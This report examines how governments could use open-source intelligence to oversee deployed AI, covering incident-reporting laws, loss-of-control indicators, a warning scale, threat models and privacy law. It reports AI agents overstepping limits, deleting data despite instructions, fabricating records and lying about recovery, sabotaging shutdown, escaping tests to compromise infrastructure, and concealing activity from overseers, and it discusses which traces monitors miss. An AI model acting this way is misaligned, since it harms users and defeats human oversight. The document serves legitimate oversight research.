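# How governments can use open-source intelligence to oversee deployed AI

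## What open-source intelligence is and why governments would use it on AI

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is the analysis of publicly available information to answer a specific question, without covert access to systems or secrets. Long before the practice had that name, decision-makers in Renaissance Venice drew on open sources, and by the late nineteenth century military staffs were systematically reading foreign newspapers, as Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi recount in *The rise of open-source intelligence* (2025). Today intelligence agencies, journalists, human rights lawyers and companies all rely on it. More recently, researchers have proposed applying the same methods to artificial intelligence. A government, or a body it funds, would study the traces that AI systems leave in public to learn how they behave once people are using them.

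Deployed AI here means AI systems that the public, firms or public bodies use outside the developers' tests. Examples include chatbots on phones, programs that rank job applications, and AI agents, which produce text and also take actions with tools, such as editing files or sending email. A model still being tested in its developer's laboratory is not deployed, even if it causes trouble outside, as happened in several of the best-known incidents of 2026.

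In this report, AI is the subject of open-source intelligence (OSINT). "AI and OSINT" can also refer to analysts using AI as a tool, to translate posts or sort images. The two overlap when an analyst uses a language model to sift posts about language models, and then the tool's errors become errors in the findings. But an agency could monitor AI with only a browser and a spreadsheet.

### From a question to a report

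Publicly available information is anything that anyone can in principle obtain, including by paying for it, such as posts, court filings, company registers and commercial satellite images. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, under which this information becomes intelligence only when someone processes it and gets it to the right audience in time to meet a specific requirement. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi give the example of photographs of destroyed tanks in Ukraine. Someone who posts a photograph and names the channel it came from is sharing information. It becomes intelligence once someone has checked the source, worked out what the photograph means for the war and sent the result to a reader who needs it. Unchecked images can mislead people. For example, an account with more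 than 500,000 followers once presented a satellite image of clouds and shadows over a desert as craters from Iranian missiles in Israel.

What counts as "public" is not always clear. Practitioners often use material that somebody released without permission, and scholars disagree about whether a definition should require a lawful origin. Bollinger and colleagues count the March 2026 exposure of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had not yet announced, as an open-source discovery. The company had left material about the model, including an internal risk assessment, in an unsecured data store.

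Intelligence work runs in a cycle, usually of direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Suppose a ministry whose staff write software with an AI coding agent hears that the agent has begun deleting files without permission. In the direction stage, an official turns the worry into a question that evidence could settle, such as whether, since its June update, the agent has deleted files that users had told it to leave alone. In the collection stage, analysts search social media, programming forums and the public pages where users file bug reports, and they save copies because posts disappear. In processing, they translate the material, establish dates and merge duplicates. Sixty incident reports (public accounts of an AI system misbehaving that have not yet been checked) might concern only twenty events.

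The analysts next test each account by checking whether the user's public code history shows the files vanishing at the stated time and whether the user could have typed the command. Perhaps six events have enough evidence to meet a threshold the team set in advance, and only those count as incidents. In a short note to the official, the team reports with moderate confidence that it found six incidents, four of them involving the same setting, and that it cannot tell how common the problem is. The official asks whether the July update fixed the setting, and the cycle starts again. Without the opening question, the analysts would have had to collect every complaint about the product.

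### Hatfield's objection

Joseph Hatfield, a scholar of intelligence, argued in 2023 that open-source intelligence (OSINT) is an incoherent category. Other intelligence disciplines are named after what they exploit, such as signals, images or human sources, while OSINT is named after its sources' lack of secrecy. The label covers social media posts, satellite pictures, financial records and network data, each of which requires skills that an older discipline already teaches. Hatfield grants that the term was useful in the 1990s, when it helped intelligence officers see the value of the new World Wide Web, but thinks it has since obscured more than it has clarified.

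Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi reply that secrecy has never clearly separated OSINT from other intelligence. Hatfield counts a source as secret if a government controls it, but terrorist groups guard their information too. Open-source techniques can also reveal closely guarded state secrets, as when the investigative group Bellingcat used them to identify Russian military intelligence officers involved in the Salisbury poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi prefer to define OSINT by what its practitioners do, which is to collect, validate and exploit publicly available material to meet an informational need. Bollinger and colleagues also define it by activity, as a structured way of finding and combining signals from scattered sources without covert collection.

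That is a reason to keep the term, but much of Hatfield's practical point still holds. Someone can know how to check and combine evidence without knowing how to read network records. A government that advertises for an "OSINT analyst" to monitor AI systems still has to decide whether it needs someone who can date a screenshot, trace a server, or distinguish a model's ordinary mistakes from more unusual behavior.

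### Where the methods come from

Conflict monitors use public video, photographs and local reports to establish what happened in an attack, where and when. The Stanley Center (2022) describes how analysts outside government used social media and commercial satellite images to track equipment losses and map how the fighting shifted after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. These analysts assume that several people could have seen an event and that it left physical traces which a second camera or a later satellite pass can confirm. By contrast, misconduct by an AI system often happens in a private window where only the user sees it, and the same request a day later may produce different behaviour.

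Sanctions trackers use vessel-position signals, port calls, company registers, customs data and similar records to find out who is really behind a shipment and where it went. They assume that the target is hiding but cannot trade without leaving records. A tanker, for example, can change its name and flag, but it keeps its hull and has to load somewhere. Much of this approach also works for firms that run AI services, since they register companies, rent servers and win public contracts, but it works badly for a copied model file, which may be running on a computer in someone's home.

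Disinformation researchers look for accounts that mislead others about who runs them or that coordinate with each other. They compare wording, posting times and shared links to find out whether apparently separate accounts belong to one operation. They assume that a human operator runs the accounts for a purpose and takes shortcuts that show up as repetition. AI makes repetition weaker evidence of coordination, because thousands of unconnected people using the same chatbot may post text with the same turns of phrase.

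Bollinger and colleagues interviewed fourteen practitioners from fields including nuclear non-proliferation, cybersecurity and human rights investigation, and also found limits to direct analogies between such fields and AI. They found differences in the goals and context of AI systems, in speed, scale and attribution (showing which model, service, firm or person is behind an event), and in how little anyone can learn from a model's inner workings.

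### What governments learn without it

Governments get much of their information about AI systems before the systems are released. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) noted that the UK and US AI Safety Institutes had voluntary agreements to test leading developers' models before release. They argued that such tests cannot fully predict later effects, because risk depends on how people use a system and which tools they attach to it. Bollinger and colleagues add that risk also depends on the workplace, including old software, operators who only half understand the system, and pressure for results. In their example, a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a thirteen-hour outage.

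Governments have depended heavily on what companies choose to tell them about AI systems after release. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports both cases.

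Legislators are now replacing this discretion with reporting deadlines. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since passed their own reporting laws.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
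| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national market surveillance authorities | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
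| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers, to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours |

When a reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. California's fifteen days run from when a developer discovers the incident, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the 72 hours earlier, once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same trigger in Illinois. All three states cut the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the period starts when a provider knows of the event and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it.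 Taylor Wessing (2025) point out that the first report may be incomplete.

Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, sets no fixed deadline in days. The AI Office, which enforces it, gained its powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

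### What the filings leave out

A short reporting deadline doesn't help governments learn about events that nobody has to report. New York's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If death or bodily injury results, it also covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), tampering with them, and loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring also counts, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that wipes a small firm's customer database and then lies to the owner about it meets none of these criteria. California and Illinois use essentially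 the same definition, and Fischer and Presta judged at the end of November 2026 that no AI breakout so far had clearly met it.

The EU definition is wider but vaguer. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers already disagree about whether it covers an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fischer and Presta think it arguably does not. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it does, but that future incidents may fall outside it. OpenAI notified the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened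 an investigation.

The state laws also bind few companies, because they apply to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Matias and Zhang (2026) object in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that such a threshold ignores what makes agents risky, which is their autonomy, their tools and the setting they work in. The threshold also misses much of what happens with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that open-weight models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Article 73 of the EU AI Act reaches further down the supply chain, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

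Even a developer with a clear duty to report serious incidents must first notice an event and classify it as serious. In September 2026, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, a public registry of software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) describes how independent researchers uncovered the case by using traces in the packages to link a May attack on the registry to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. The case is only an analogy for deployed AI because the agents were OpenAI's own. The public traces did not establish what the agents had tried to do, but they gave regulators a reason to question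 OpenAI about activity it had not formally reported.

Filings made to one government are also hard for other governments to obtain. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's begin a year later. New York's office can choose whether to share reports with other governmental bodies, so a government elsewhere that wants to know how the same model behaves among its own citizens has no right to see them.

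Public sources avoid several of these obstacles. An analyst can save posts about minor incidents as easily as posts about disasters, whichever company made the model and whether or not that company has filed a report. In 2024, Stein and colleagues suggested that government units that catalogue AI risks could monitor public channels for evidence of harm as a cheap first step before mandatory schemes. Civil society groups were already compiling AI incident databases this way, and the UK has since funded the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches posts on the social media platform X for reports of AI misbehaviour.

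Bollinger and colleagues make the fullest case for going further. They argue that the work can begin without classified access, regulatory powers or the cooperation of developers, and that people outside government can do it too. They acknowledge that OSINT cannot by itself detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because much of the best evidence, such as internal logs, stays inside companies. Their optimism warrants some caution because they have not tested their frameworks on a confirmed case of loss of control, since they know of none, and because their expert adviser works at the think tank that runs the Observatory.

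Checking and supplementing official channels is a more modest use of open-source intelligence, and it requires less confidence in the method. All three state laws provide for members of the public, as well as developers, to report critical safety incidents. In California and New York, the agency must review developers' reports but may decide whether to review those from the public, so an outside report's influence will depend heavily on how well its author has checked the evidence.

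## Deciding what to look for and where it would show

"Loss of control" is too broad a phrase to search for. An AI policy practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that it covers a "very wide spectrum", and they note that it can describe both a chatbot getting around one of its safety rules and a superintelligent agent resisting shutdown. Analysts need a narrower question, from which they can derive an indicator (a behaviour that would suggest the problem is real) and then a trace (the evidence this behaviour would leave where outsiders can see it).

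### From a worry to a trace

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, posted on X about OpenClaw, an AI agent she had connected to her inbox. She had told it to "confirm before acting", but then watched it rapidly delete her email. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces the post, which had close to 10 million views by the time Fortune (2026) covered it.

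A minister who read the post might ask whether AI agents are getting harder to stop. If the ministry mainly uses agents to write software, its analysts could narrow this to "Are coding agents overriding stop commands more often?" They would still need to define each part of that question. They have to list the products they will cover, and Yue's case falls outside the list because her agent was handling email. They might count only explicit orders to halt, given while the agent is working, as stop commands and keep standing rules such as "confirm before acting" separate. To measure "more often", they need two periods to compare and an estimate of how much people used the agents in each, because complaints grow with use.

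The indicator could then be that an agent takes another action of the kind the user told it to stop, after the order has reached it. The last condition matters because an order can be lost or delayed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, when software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. A stop command typed on a phone might also wait in a queue until the agent finishes its current task. Both faults are dangerous for the user, but neither shows that a model disregarded an order it had received.

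If a coding agent overrode a stop command, the user might post a screenshot showing when the command was given and when the agent next acted. Other traces could include a log in a public bug report, changes in a public code history after the command, or a release note in which the developer admits a fault. The analysts should also decide in advance what evidence would lead them to conclude that no override occurred. For example, every complaint might involve the same broken stop button, and the complaints might end once the developer repairs it.

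Incident databases can point analysts to such traces but are poor substitutes for them. The AI Incident Database reports that Yue's agent tried to delete her emails, while the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds. An analyst who added up entries from both databases would count this event twice, and would still need Yue's original post to learn what she reported.

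### Seven indicators of loss of control

Analysts can take some indicators from published work. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose seven in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They adapted a method called indications and warning, which US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. An indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it is happening. To compile the list, they drew on four closed-door discussions with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, as well as follow-up interviews and two crisis simulations.

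| Indicator | What the AI system does | Signs that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent reasoning records; invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with the target's susceptibility |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstating or omitting key facts | Different answers in tests and in real use, or to different kinds of user |
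| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Concealed errors; a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains tools, access or other resources beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections or permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong goal, which training failed to expose | Success by harmful methods; failure in unfamiliar settings |
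| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less truthful or less compliant with safety rules | Unlogged changes to the model; unexpected shifts in its parameters |

Most of these signs are easier to see from inside a company. An outsider can't inspect a model's parameters and will rarely see its full reasoning. Much of the evidence that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected comes from experiments. In one set of trials by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced sabotage in some models but didn't end it. These results are a good reason to look for the same behaviour in deployed agents, but they don't show how often it happens there.

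Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' main example from real use is a coding agent made by the software company Replit. In 2025 the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the user that the deletion could not be reversed. They see three indicators here: deception, self-preservation and scheming.

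The public facts support some of these labels better than others. The fake records and the false statement are visible, and they misled the user. But to call the behaviour self-preservation, an analyst has to believe that the agent hid its mistake to avoid correction. An agent that filled an empty table with made-up data to get the software working again could leave much the same traces. Yue's case raises a different problem, since none of the seven indicators clearly covers an agent that forgets an instruction. A government could solve both problems by first recording what the agent did ("continued after a stop command", "gave false information about recovery") and adding an indicator only where the evidence supports it.

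### Placing a report on the warning scale

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a warning scale, modelled partly on the UK's terrorism threat levels. It runs from 0 to 5.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
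| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system; or growing frequency, sophistication or coordination |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Failed controls and corrective measures, with harm at scale; or a system that has acted autonomously on misaligned goals, with cascading effects |

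The scale describes the overall situation, so a single report matters for what it adds to the existing evidence. Suppose analysts verify that one company's coding agent kept deleting files after a stop command reached it. Because this happened in real use, Levels 0 and 1 no longer fit. If it is the only such case, the situation fits Level 2, which covers isolated incidents. If the analysts then find the same behaviour at several companies, the evidence begins to support Level 3.

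Cases with several indicators are harder to place on the scale. The Replit case is a single incident, which suggests Level 2, but two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3. With three indicators, concealment and measurable harm, it also meets most of the first set of criteria for Level 4. The scale does not make clear whether a case must meet all of those criteria.

The same difficulty arose when the think tank applied its scale to the incidents of summer 2026. In one, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) identifies three indicators in this case. It still places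 the case at Level 2, along with incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests, because the behaviour had reached real systems and the incidents all pointed to unauthorised resource acquisition. Another analyst could use the same scale to argue for Level 4.

A government that adopts the scale should therefore write down which criteria a case must meet in combination, and publish the evidence alongside the level. Otherwise the level could rise or fall because a different analyst rated the case.

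### What the Arcadia Impact study looked for

Bollinger and colleagues asked where an AI system outside human control would leave evidence. They carried out their June 2026 study over twelve weeks through the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, drawing on fourteen expert interviews and literature on open-source investigation, cyber threat intelligence, AI safety and technology governance. They then built two threat models, each describing the adversary, its capabilities, the infrastructure it needs and its victims.

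In the first model, an AI agent escapes its developer's control and gathers resources. Bollinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent inside a leading laboratory that obtains extra computing power, copies itself to outside servers and pays for more capacity with cryptocurrency. They judged in June that current systems had not fully demonstrated the capabilities needed to do this, but were quickly getting closer.

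In the other model, an agent exceeds its role inside an institution that legitimately gave it access. In this scenario, which would require no new capabilities, a defence ministry uses an AI system to manage supplies. The system pursues efficiency targets in ways that depart from commanders' intentions, while giving its overseers plausible explanations. After six months the ministry depends on it too heavily to override it easily, and troops at the front run short of supplies.

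An escaping agent has to get computing power, money or access, and those dealings could leave traces with outside companies. The supply system already has what it needs, so it doesn't have to make such deals. Outsiders might notice contracts going to fewer suppliers, amendments that widen the system's remit, or officials calling a service "AI-driven" instead of "AI-assisted", but ministries change suppliers for many ordinary reasons. Bollinger and colleagues say in their summary that current methods can monitor this kind of compromise, but their detailed analysis concludes that open sources are unlikely to catch it directly. The more cautious conclusion is easier to defend, and it means that the threat closer to existing technology is also harder to see from outside.

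They identify twelve traces and rate each for feasibility, meaning how readily analysts could detect it, and for its value as evidence.

| Feasibility | Value | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Transcripts from users showing manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour; output far out of proportion to the task |
| Medium | High | Network traffic to companies that run AI models; plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing |
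| Low, or high with regulatory access | High | Unexpected outside connections or copies of a system |
| High | Medium | Procurement, budget and regulatory records; public code repositories and leaked keys; AI incident databases |
| Medium | Medium | Vendors' security weaknesses; recurring patterns in agents' infrastructure; unusual chains of decisions |
| Medium | Low | Continuous activity at a pace no human could sustain |

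User transcripts rate well because people already post them, and the Loss of Control Observatory bases its work on collecting them. Network traffic can also reveal an agent, because one that relies on a leading model must send each step of its reasoning to one of a few companies. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that monitoring this traffic was "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". However, cloud providers and model companies can see far more of it than an outside analyst can. Many ordinary developers also send requests to the same companies all day, so an analyst can learn little from volume alone. A government that wants to use this trace will probably need legal access to private data, which is not open-source intelligence.

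### How visibility falls as systems move to local machines

Visibility also depends on where an agent runs. When an organisation hosts an agent in the cloud, the model company may log its requests and the organisation can record each tool it uses, so an investigator with legal powers can ask at least these two for evidence. An outside analyst sees almost nothing unless someone makes a mistake, such as leaving a dashboard open to the internet, where a scan for exposed servers might find it.

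Some agents come built into commercial software. The vendor can compare behaviour across all its customers, but each customer sees only its own activity. Outsiders can examine the vendor's public security record and any list of software components it publishes. They can use these to assess the product before anything goes wrong, but they can learn little from them about what the agent is doing now.

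Other agents split their work between the user's computer and the model company's servers. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can edit files on the user's computer while sending its reasoning tasks to Anthropic. Records of the file changes stay with the user, and Anthropic receives the requests. Someone monitoring the network could see the connection between the two, but could not easily distinguish an agent's misbehavior from a programmer's heavy use.

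In a fully local system, the model and the agent both run on the operator's own hardware. No model company receives requests or sends a bill, and the detailed records stay on that hardware. Outsiders may learn of the system only when it affects somebody else, such as by contributing faulty code to a public project or sending messages to a stranger. If the stranger reports the messages, that report could be the only public record of them.

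Open-source analysts therefore start with little visibility even into cloud systems. Local use most sharply reduces the number of other parties who could supply evidence. This matters because people can also remove safety training from models they download. Bollinger and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of 8,608 repositories of such modified models, which together had 43.1 million downloads. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

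Several interviewees worried less about local agents because they thought models on consumer hardware reasoned poorly. This may not be reassuring for long, because the University of Toronto computer worm ran on local models.

### How far the comparison with human adversaries holds

Threat analysts usually study people, and they know a good deal about a new opponent before it acts. A newly discovered Russian-backed hacking group, for example, has a budget, a legal position and a political context. One experienced investigator told Bollinger and colleagues that comparing AI systems with such groups was "more restrictive than helpful", because an escaped agent would have none of that background. The objection is weaker for an agent inside an institution, where analysts can study its assigned task, its permissions and the people it answers to.

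A software engineer among the interviewees took nearly the opposite view. Agents increasingly use the same devices and websites as people, so the engineer thought searching for technical differences was futile and preferred to monitor agents much as security teams monitor humans. This works for oversight when the harmful act is the same whoever commits it, such as stealing a password. It doesn't help a regulator who needs to know whether a product acted without its user's approval.

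Three experts in cybersecurity, threat modelling and AI safety assessed which behaviours might distinguish an autonomous AI system from a person misusing AI. This part of the study rests on their interviews alone. All three thought timing was a weak sign, since a capable system could work at a human pace, either deliberately or because its task required it. Practitioners interviewed for another part of the study were more positive about timing. They cited an agent that had been active on a code repository for 56 hours without a break, but they expected this sort of clue to become less useful.

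The three experts had more confidence in disproportionate output as a warning sign. Human attackers tend to do the minimum needed, so a person might disguise a single function in a program where an AI system would disguise the entire codebase. Another warning sign is great skill devoted to a trivial end. The July attack on Hugging Face, which came after the study, fits this description. OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the aim as finding out how an evaluation was grading the agents.

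One matching case does not validate the framework, which was written without a confirmed case to test it against. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in its own systems, so the attack provides little evidence of what public sources would have revealed. AI products also often do more than a task requires in harmless use. For example, a coding agent asked to fix one line may rewrite the whole file. Analysts would need to know how a product normally behaves before treating such behavior as suspicious.

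The experts were most doubtful about detecting intent. One said that analysts can observe behaviour but not goals, and another noted that scientists have not established whether current AI systems have goals in the way humans do. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly argues that calling software "rogue" in news coverage treats it as a person and obscures other important issues. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in calling an AI system a "threat actor", but keep the term because it gives investigators a shared vocabulary.

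Analysts can avoid much of this dispute by asking what agents did. For example, they can establish that agents left messages for one another on an old public wiki, as Kapoor and Narayanan report OpenAI's agents did, without deciding whether the agents were plotting. They still have to consider different explanations, including a human operator's instructions, an ordinary fault and a staged performance. Staging is a real possibility, since later analysis of one social network built for AI agents suggested that people ran or directed a significant proportion of the accounts.

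### Matching questions to sources

The same steps work for harms unrelated to loss of control, where analysts often don't need to consider intent. An abusive image harms the person it depicts regardless of why the model produced it, and analysts can find insecure code without a theory of the AI system's goals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,700 AI-generated files from public repositories, which found security vulnerabilities in about 12% of the code.

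| Oversight question | Public sources to try first |
|---|---|
| Are coding agents overriding stop commands? | User transcripts, bug reports, public code histories, release notes |
| Are agents obtaining access that nobody gave them? | Victims' disclosures, software registries, domain and certificate records |
| Is a public body giving an AI system more authority than it approved? | Contracts and amendments, budgets, audits, freedom-of-information replies |
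| Is an image generator producing abusive images of real people? | Victims' complaints, reports from hotlines and charities, court filings |
| Is a chatbot giving dangerous medical or legal advice? | Share links, consumer complaints, court filings, answers to repeated test questions |
| Does a hiring system treat some groups unfairly? | Tribunal decisions, published audits, applicants' complaints |
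| Is AI-written software introducing security flaws? | Public code repositories, vulnerability databases, security advisories |

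## What the law allows a state to collect from public posts

User transcripts are among the best public evidence of how AI systems behave, but they also contain information about people. Suppose a woman posts a screenshot on X, under her own name, to complain that a chatbot invented a drug interaction. The screenshot shows which medicine she takes. It also shows an email she pasted earlier in the conversation, from her sister, about the sister's depression. An official who saves the post to study the chatbot now holds health data about both women, though the sister posted nothing.

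Anyone may read a public post, but a government that saves it takes on legal duties. Data-protection law applies to collecting and storing information as well as publishing it. Human-rights law applies too, because a state can combine thousands of posts, keep them for years and act against the people who wrote them. People who expect this may stop posting. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, warns of this "chilling effect" in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The effect would also damage the evidence for AI oversight, since analysts depend on users continuing to complain in public.

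### The tests in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, and a username is often enough to identify someone. A public body therefore needs a legal basis before it collects public posts. Consent rarely provides one because, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains, people who put their data on an open page have not agreed to scraping (automated copying) for a particular purpose.

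When a public authority collects public posts as part of its official work, it needs a task in the public interest that EU or national law lays down. It can't rely on its "legitimate interests", as companies usually do after weighing them against the rights of the people concerned. A ministry's lawyers therefore have to start by finding the law that gives it such a task. This will be easier for an authority that enforces the AI Act than for a ministry with only a general concern about chatbots.

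The ministry must then show it needs the data. The EDPB asks whether the collection would achieve its purpose and whether a less intrusive method would work equally well. If bug reports without names can show whether a coding agent ignores stop commands, the ministry has no good reason to copy personal accounts. If it does need posts, it should define narrow search criteria in advance, leave out sites used mainly by children, filter out items such as phone numbers, and replace names with codes where it can. The EDPB's guidelines are a consultation draft from July 2026 and cover only private organisations that scrape data to train generative AI. They don't bind a ministry that monitors chatbots, but they interpret provisions the ministry must also follow.

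Data about health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation fall into "special categories", which nobody may process without a further exception. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public about themselves. It might cover the woman's medicine but can't cover her sister's depression. The EDPB thinks a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *GC and Others*, may also help organisations that pick up such data incidentally despite serious efforts to avoid it. That would suit a project on coding agents better than one on medical advice, whose analysts would search for health conversations on purpose.

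The GDPR relaxes several rules for scientific research and statistics. Provided they protect the people concerned, researchers may reuse data more freely and keep it longer, and national law can let them process special categories of data. A study of trends in AI misbehaviour could qualify, but a regulator building a case against a named person would find it much harder to call its work research.

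Organisations must normally tell people that they hold their data, but they may skip individual notices that would take disproportionate effort. In one EDPB example, a company that gathers old posts from thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers, can publish a general notice instead. In another, a company that collects recent discussions among 5,000 people must inform each of them, because it can see their names and email addresses. A monitoring team that ends up with a few hundred recent posts from active accounts looks more like the second company. It could save effort by notifying only the people whose posts it keeps, but it would have to explain why it didn't notify the others.

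### When looking becomes surveillance in the UK

The UK kept most of these rules when it left the EU, including the need for a public task with a basis in law. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, public authorities must also respect private life and free expression. Any interference must have a legal basis and be proportionate to a legitimate aim. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Rotaru v Romania* (2000) that even public information can fall within private life when authorities systematically collect and store it. In *Catt v United Kingdom* (2019), it found that British police had violated the rights of an elderly peace campaigner by keeping records of his attendance at demonstrations.

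Under a separate statute, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, officials need an authorisation for "directed surveillance" when they covertly watch someone for a specific investigation in a way likely to reveal private information. According to government guidance, a first look at a site to see whether it is of interest is unlikely to need authorisation, but officials should consider it once they systematically collect and record information about a particular person or group.

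There is no fixed number of visits at which studying an AI agent becomes studying its developer. An analyst who saves a developer's post about a runaway coding agent, and returns once to see whether the developer has corrected it, is probably still studying the agent. If the analyst reads everything the developer writes for six weeks to find out where he works and whether he is honest, the developer has become the subject. An analyst who befriends him under a false name may need a different authorisation, for a covert human source. Only certain public bodies can grant these authorisations, and only for listed purposes such as national security or preventing crime, so a department that wants to follow one user closely may have no lawful way to do it.

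### The First Amendment limit in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, including free speech. Exceptions apply if a statute or the person concerned expressly authorises the record, or if it is pertinent to an authorised law-enforcement activity. The Act protects US citizens and permanent residents. A complaint about a chatbot is speech, so an agency that files it under the writer's name may breach the Act unless an exception applies, even though the writer published it.

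Much of the rest of the Act applies only when an agency retrieves records by name or another personal identifier. An agency that does so must publish a notice describing the system. It can avoid many of these requirements by filing cases under the product and an incident number, and by removing account names when it receives the records. These steps do not fully settle the First Amendment question, because courts have applied the Act's First Amendment restriction to records outside systems indexed by personal identifier.

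Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to collect publicly available information about Americans under procedures that the Attorney General approves. The Defense Department's procedures prohibit collecting it solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects. A civilian agency that tests AI models can't use these powers because it is not an intelligence agency.

### The Dutch army's Land Information Manoeuvre Centre

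In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the Dutch army set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC) to inform its own decisions, help civil authorities and practise what it called information-driven operations. Over eight months, a total of 151 people worked there and produced 87 reports. The early ones covered infections by region and intensive-care beds by hospital. From April the analysts added burnt 5G masts, pressure on food banks and young people's compliance with the Covid rules. In June they began a weekly report on disinformation, including stories about Bill Gates. The mailing list grew to 94 addressees, according to the official inquiry's report, *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought") by the Onderzoekscommissie LIMC.

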